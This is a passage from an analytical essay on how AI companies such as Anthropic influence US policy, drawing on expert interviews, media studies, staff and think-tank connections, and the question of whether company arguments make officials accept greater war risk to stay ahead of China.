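Interviews can uncover private contacts that documents leave out. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts in January and February 2024, including a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

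| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

One interviewee said companies had told policymakers that the United States must avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. Interviewees worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that large companies might use to keep out small ones. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

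The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Trump's second term and most of the decisions in which the companies had a stake. Its figures are counts of the interviews that raised each method, so they measure what informed people noticed in early 2024, not how often each method worked. Interviewees also have their own reasons for what they say, since lobbyists benefit from looking powerful and officials prefer to look independent. Fortune's profile of Aschenbrenner has the same weakness, since it relied partly on his friends and investors.

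News reports have a similar bias, because journalists write about lobbying when it looks suspicious or succeeds and seldom cover routine meetings that lead nowhere. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched articles about large international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence. They found 249 instances, and companies' efforts to shape how people talk about AI were among the most common. Appeals to the national interest were among the arguments that most often accompanied them. The total is good evidence that companies use these methods, but it doesn't show how often the methods work.

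The most demanding method is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs a single decision from drafts, meetings and messages. A company can only have influenced a decision if its request reached officials before they decided, but that timing alone doesn't prove influence. Amodei met this condition on the H20 chip, but so did the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, who asked for the same ban in the same month. To show that Amodei had influence, a researcher would need evidence that the committee's request couldn't explain, such as a memo in which a Commerce Department official relied on his essay.

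Sacks's phone call to Trump in May 2026 is a better case, because Trump dropped an order after it, which makes it fairly clear what would have happened without the call. But Sacks was one of Trump's advisers, not the head of an AI company. Nobody has traced a comparable change to Amodei, Altman or Aschenbrenner. Such cases come to light only when somebody talks, so the lack of one is weaker evidence against their influence than it would be if White House records were open.

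### Shared beliefs and shared staff

Some officials and executives think alike because the same people have held both kinds of job. Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then worked for Wang at Scale AI before returning to the White House and signing the Action Plan. He was already warning allies about Chinese technology in 2019, so his views on China can't come only from his time at the company. Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now leads national security policy at Anthropic. When Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, it is partly asking the government to continue work he did as an official.

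Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much officials' moves to AI companies mattered in 2024. Some expected these moves to become much more common once the United States had AI regulations, because companies would value the people who wrote the rules they had to follow. An official who hopes for such a job may avoid offending a future employer even if nobody lobbies him.

Think tanks also connect the companies with governments. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei thanked nine people outside his staff for comments, including Jason Matheny of RAND, Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. All three organisations advise governments on technology and security. Fontaine and Cuéllar are also trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the company's board.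 Matheny was a trustee until December 2023, when he left to avoid conflicts with his work at RAND. Amodei also thanked Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded the political network that received Anthropic's $20 million.

These connections show that Amodei can get a hearing from people whom officials trust, but not who persuaded whom. Matheny served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which began work two years before Amodei co-founded Anthropic, and he may have taught Amodei more about China than Amodei taught him. Someone who reads a draft may also disagree with it, and both RAND and Carnegie have published work at odds with parts of Amodei's strategy. Wei himself was a fellow at RAND when he studied the companies' influence, so the network includes some of the people who study it.

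The connections still matter when counting opinions. An official who reads similar warnings from Anthropic, a CNAS report and a former White House adviser may take them for three independent judgements, although the writers have discussed the subject with one another for years. The same caution applies to Amodei and Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner used to work at a charitable fund with Avital Balwit, later Amodei's chief of staff, and Nick Beckstead, who ran that fund, is another of the people Amodei thanked. They may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

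### Would officials risk more to stop China?

The most serious effect that critics fear is that the companies' case will make officials more willing to accept high costs, including war, to keep China from getting ahead. A simple calculation shows how it could. Suppose an action would cut the chance that China gets AGI first by 20 percentage points, and an official thinks a decisive Chinese victory would be as bad as a war. The highest risk of war that the official should accept is then

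20% × the probability that being first is decisive.

An official who puts that probability at 10% should accept a 2% risk of war. If an essay or a briefing persuades the official to raise it to 40%, the acceptable risk rises to 8%, although nothing about China has changed. These numbers are illustrative too, but with other numbers a stronger belief that a lead is decisive can still make a reckless policy look reasonable.

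To show that the companies had influenced a government, a researcher would need to find officials accepting a risk or sacrifice that they had refused before, and giving the companies' reasons for it. Speeches about winning would be poor evidence, because officials can call something vital without giving up anything for it. The Pentagon might, for example, ask for plans to disable Chinese data centres and cite the danger of falling behind in AGI. Or a president who had been vague about defending Taiwan might firmly promise to do so and cite the need to keep its chip factories. The researcher would also have to rule out other causes, such as the growth of China's armed forces, which has worried American planners since long before ChatGPT.

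An experiment could separate these causes better than documents can. In a study published in 2020, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented current and former members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical military crisis and varied what they told them about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when told that the public supported it. A similar study could present American officials with a hypothetical crisis over Chinese AI, have half of them first read a company leader's argument that a short lead is decisive, and ask both groups what risks they would take. Nobody seems to have run such a study, and it would measure only the immediate effect of one text on people who knew they were being studied.

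So far the Trump administration seems unwilling to give up much for a lead in AI, since it relaxed its export limits in return for Chinese rare earths. Officials who believed that second place in AI meant subjugation would probably have accepted a shortage of rare-earth magnets. The administration might behave differently in a crisis, or if American companies reported that AGI was a few months away. Officials would then depend heavily on the companies to tell them whether such a report was true.
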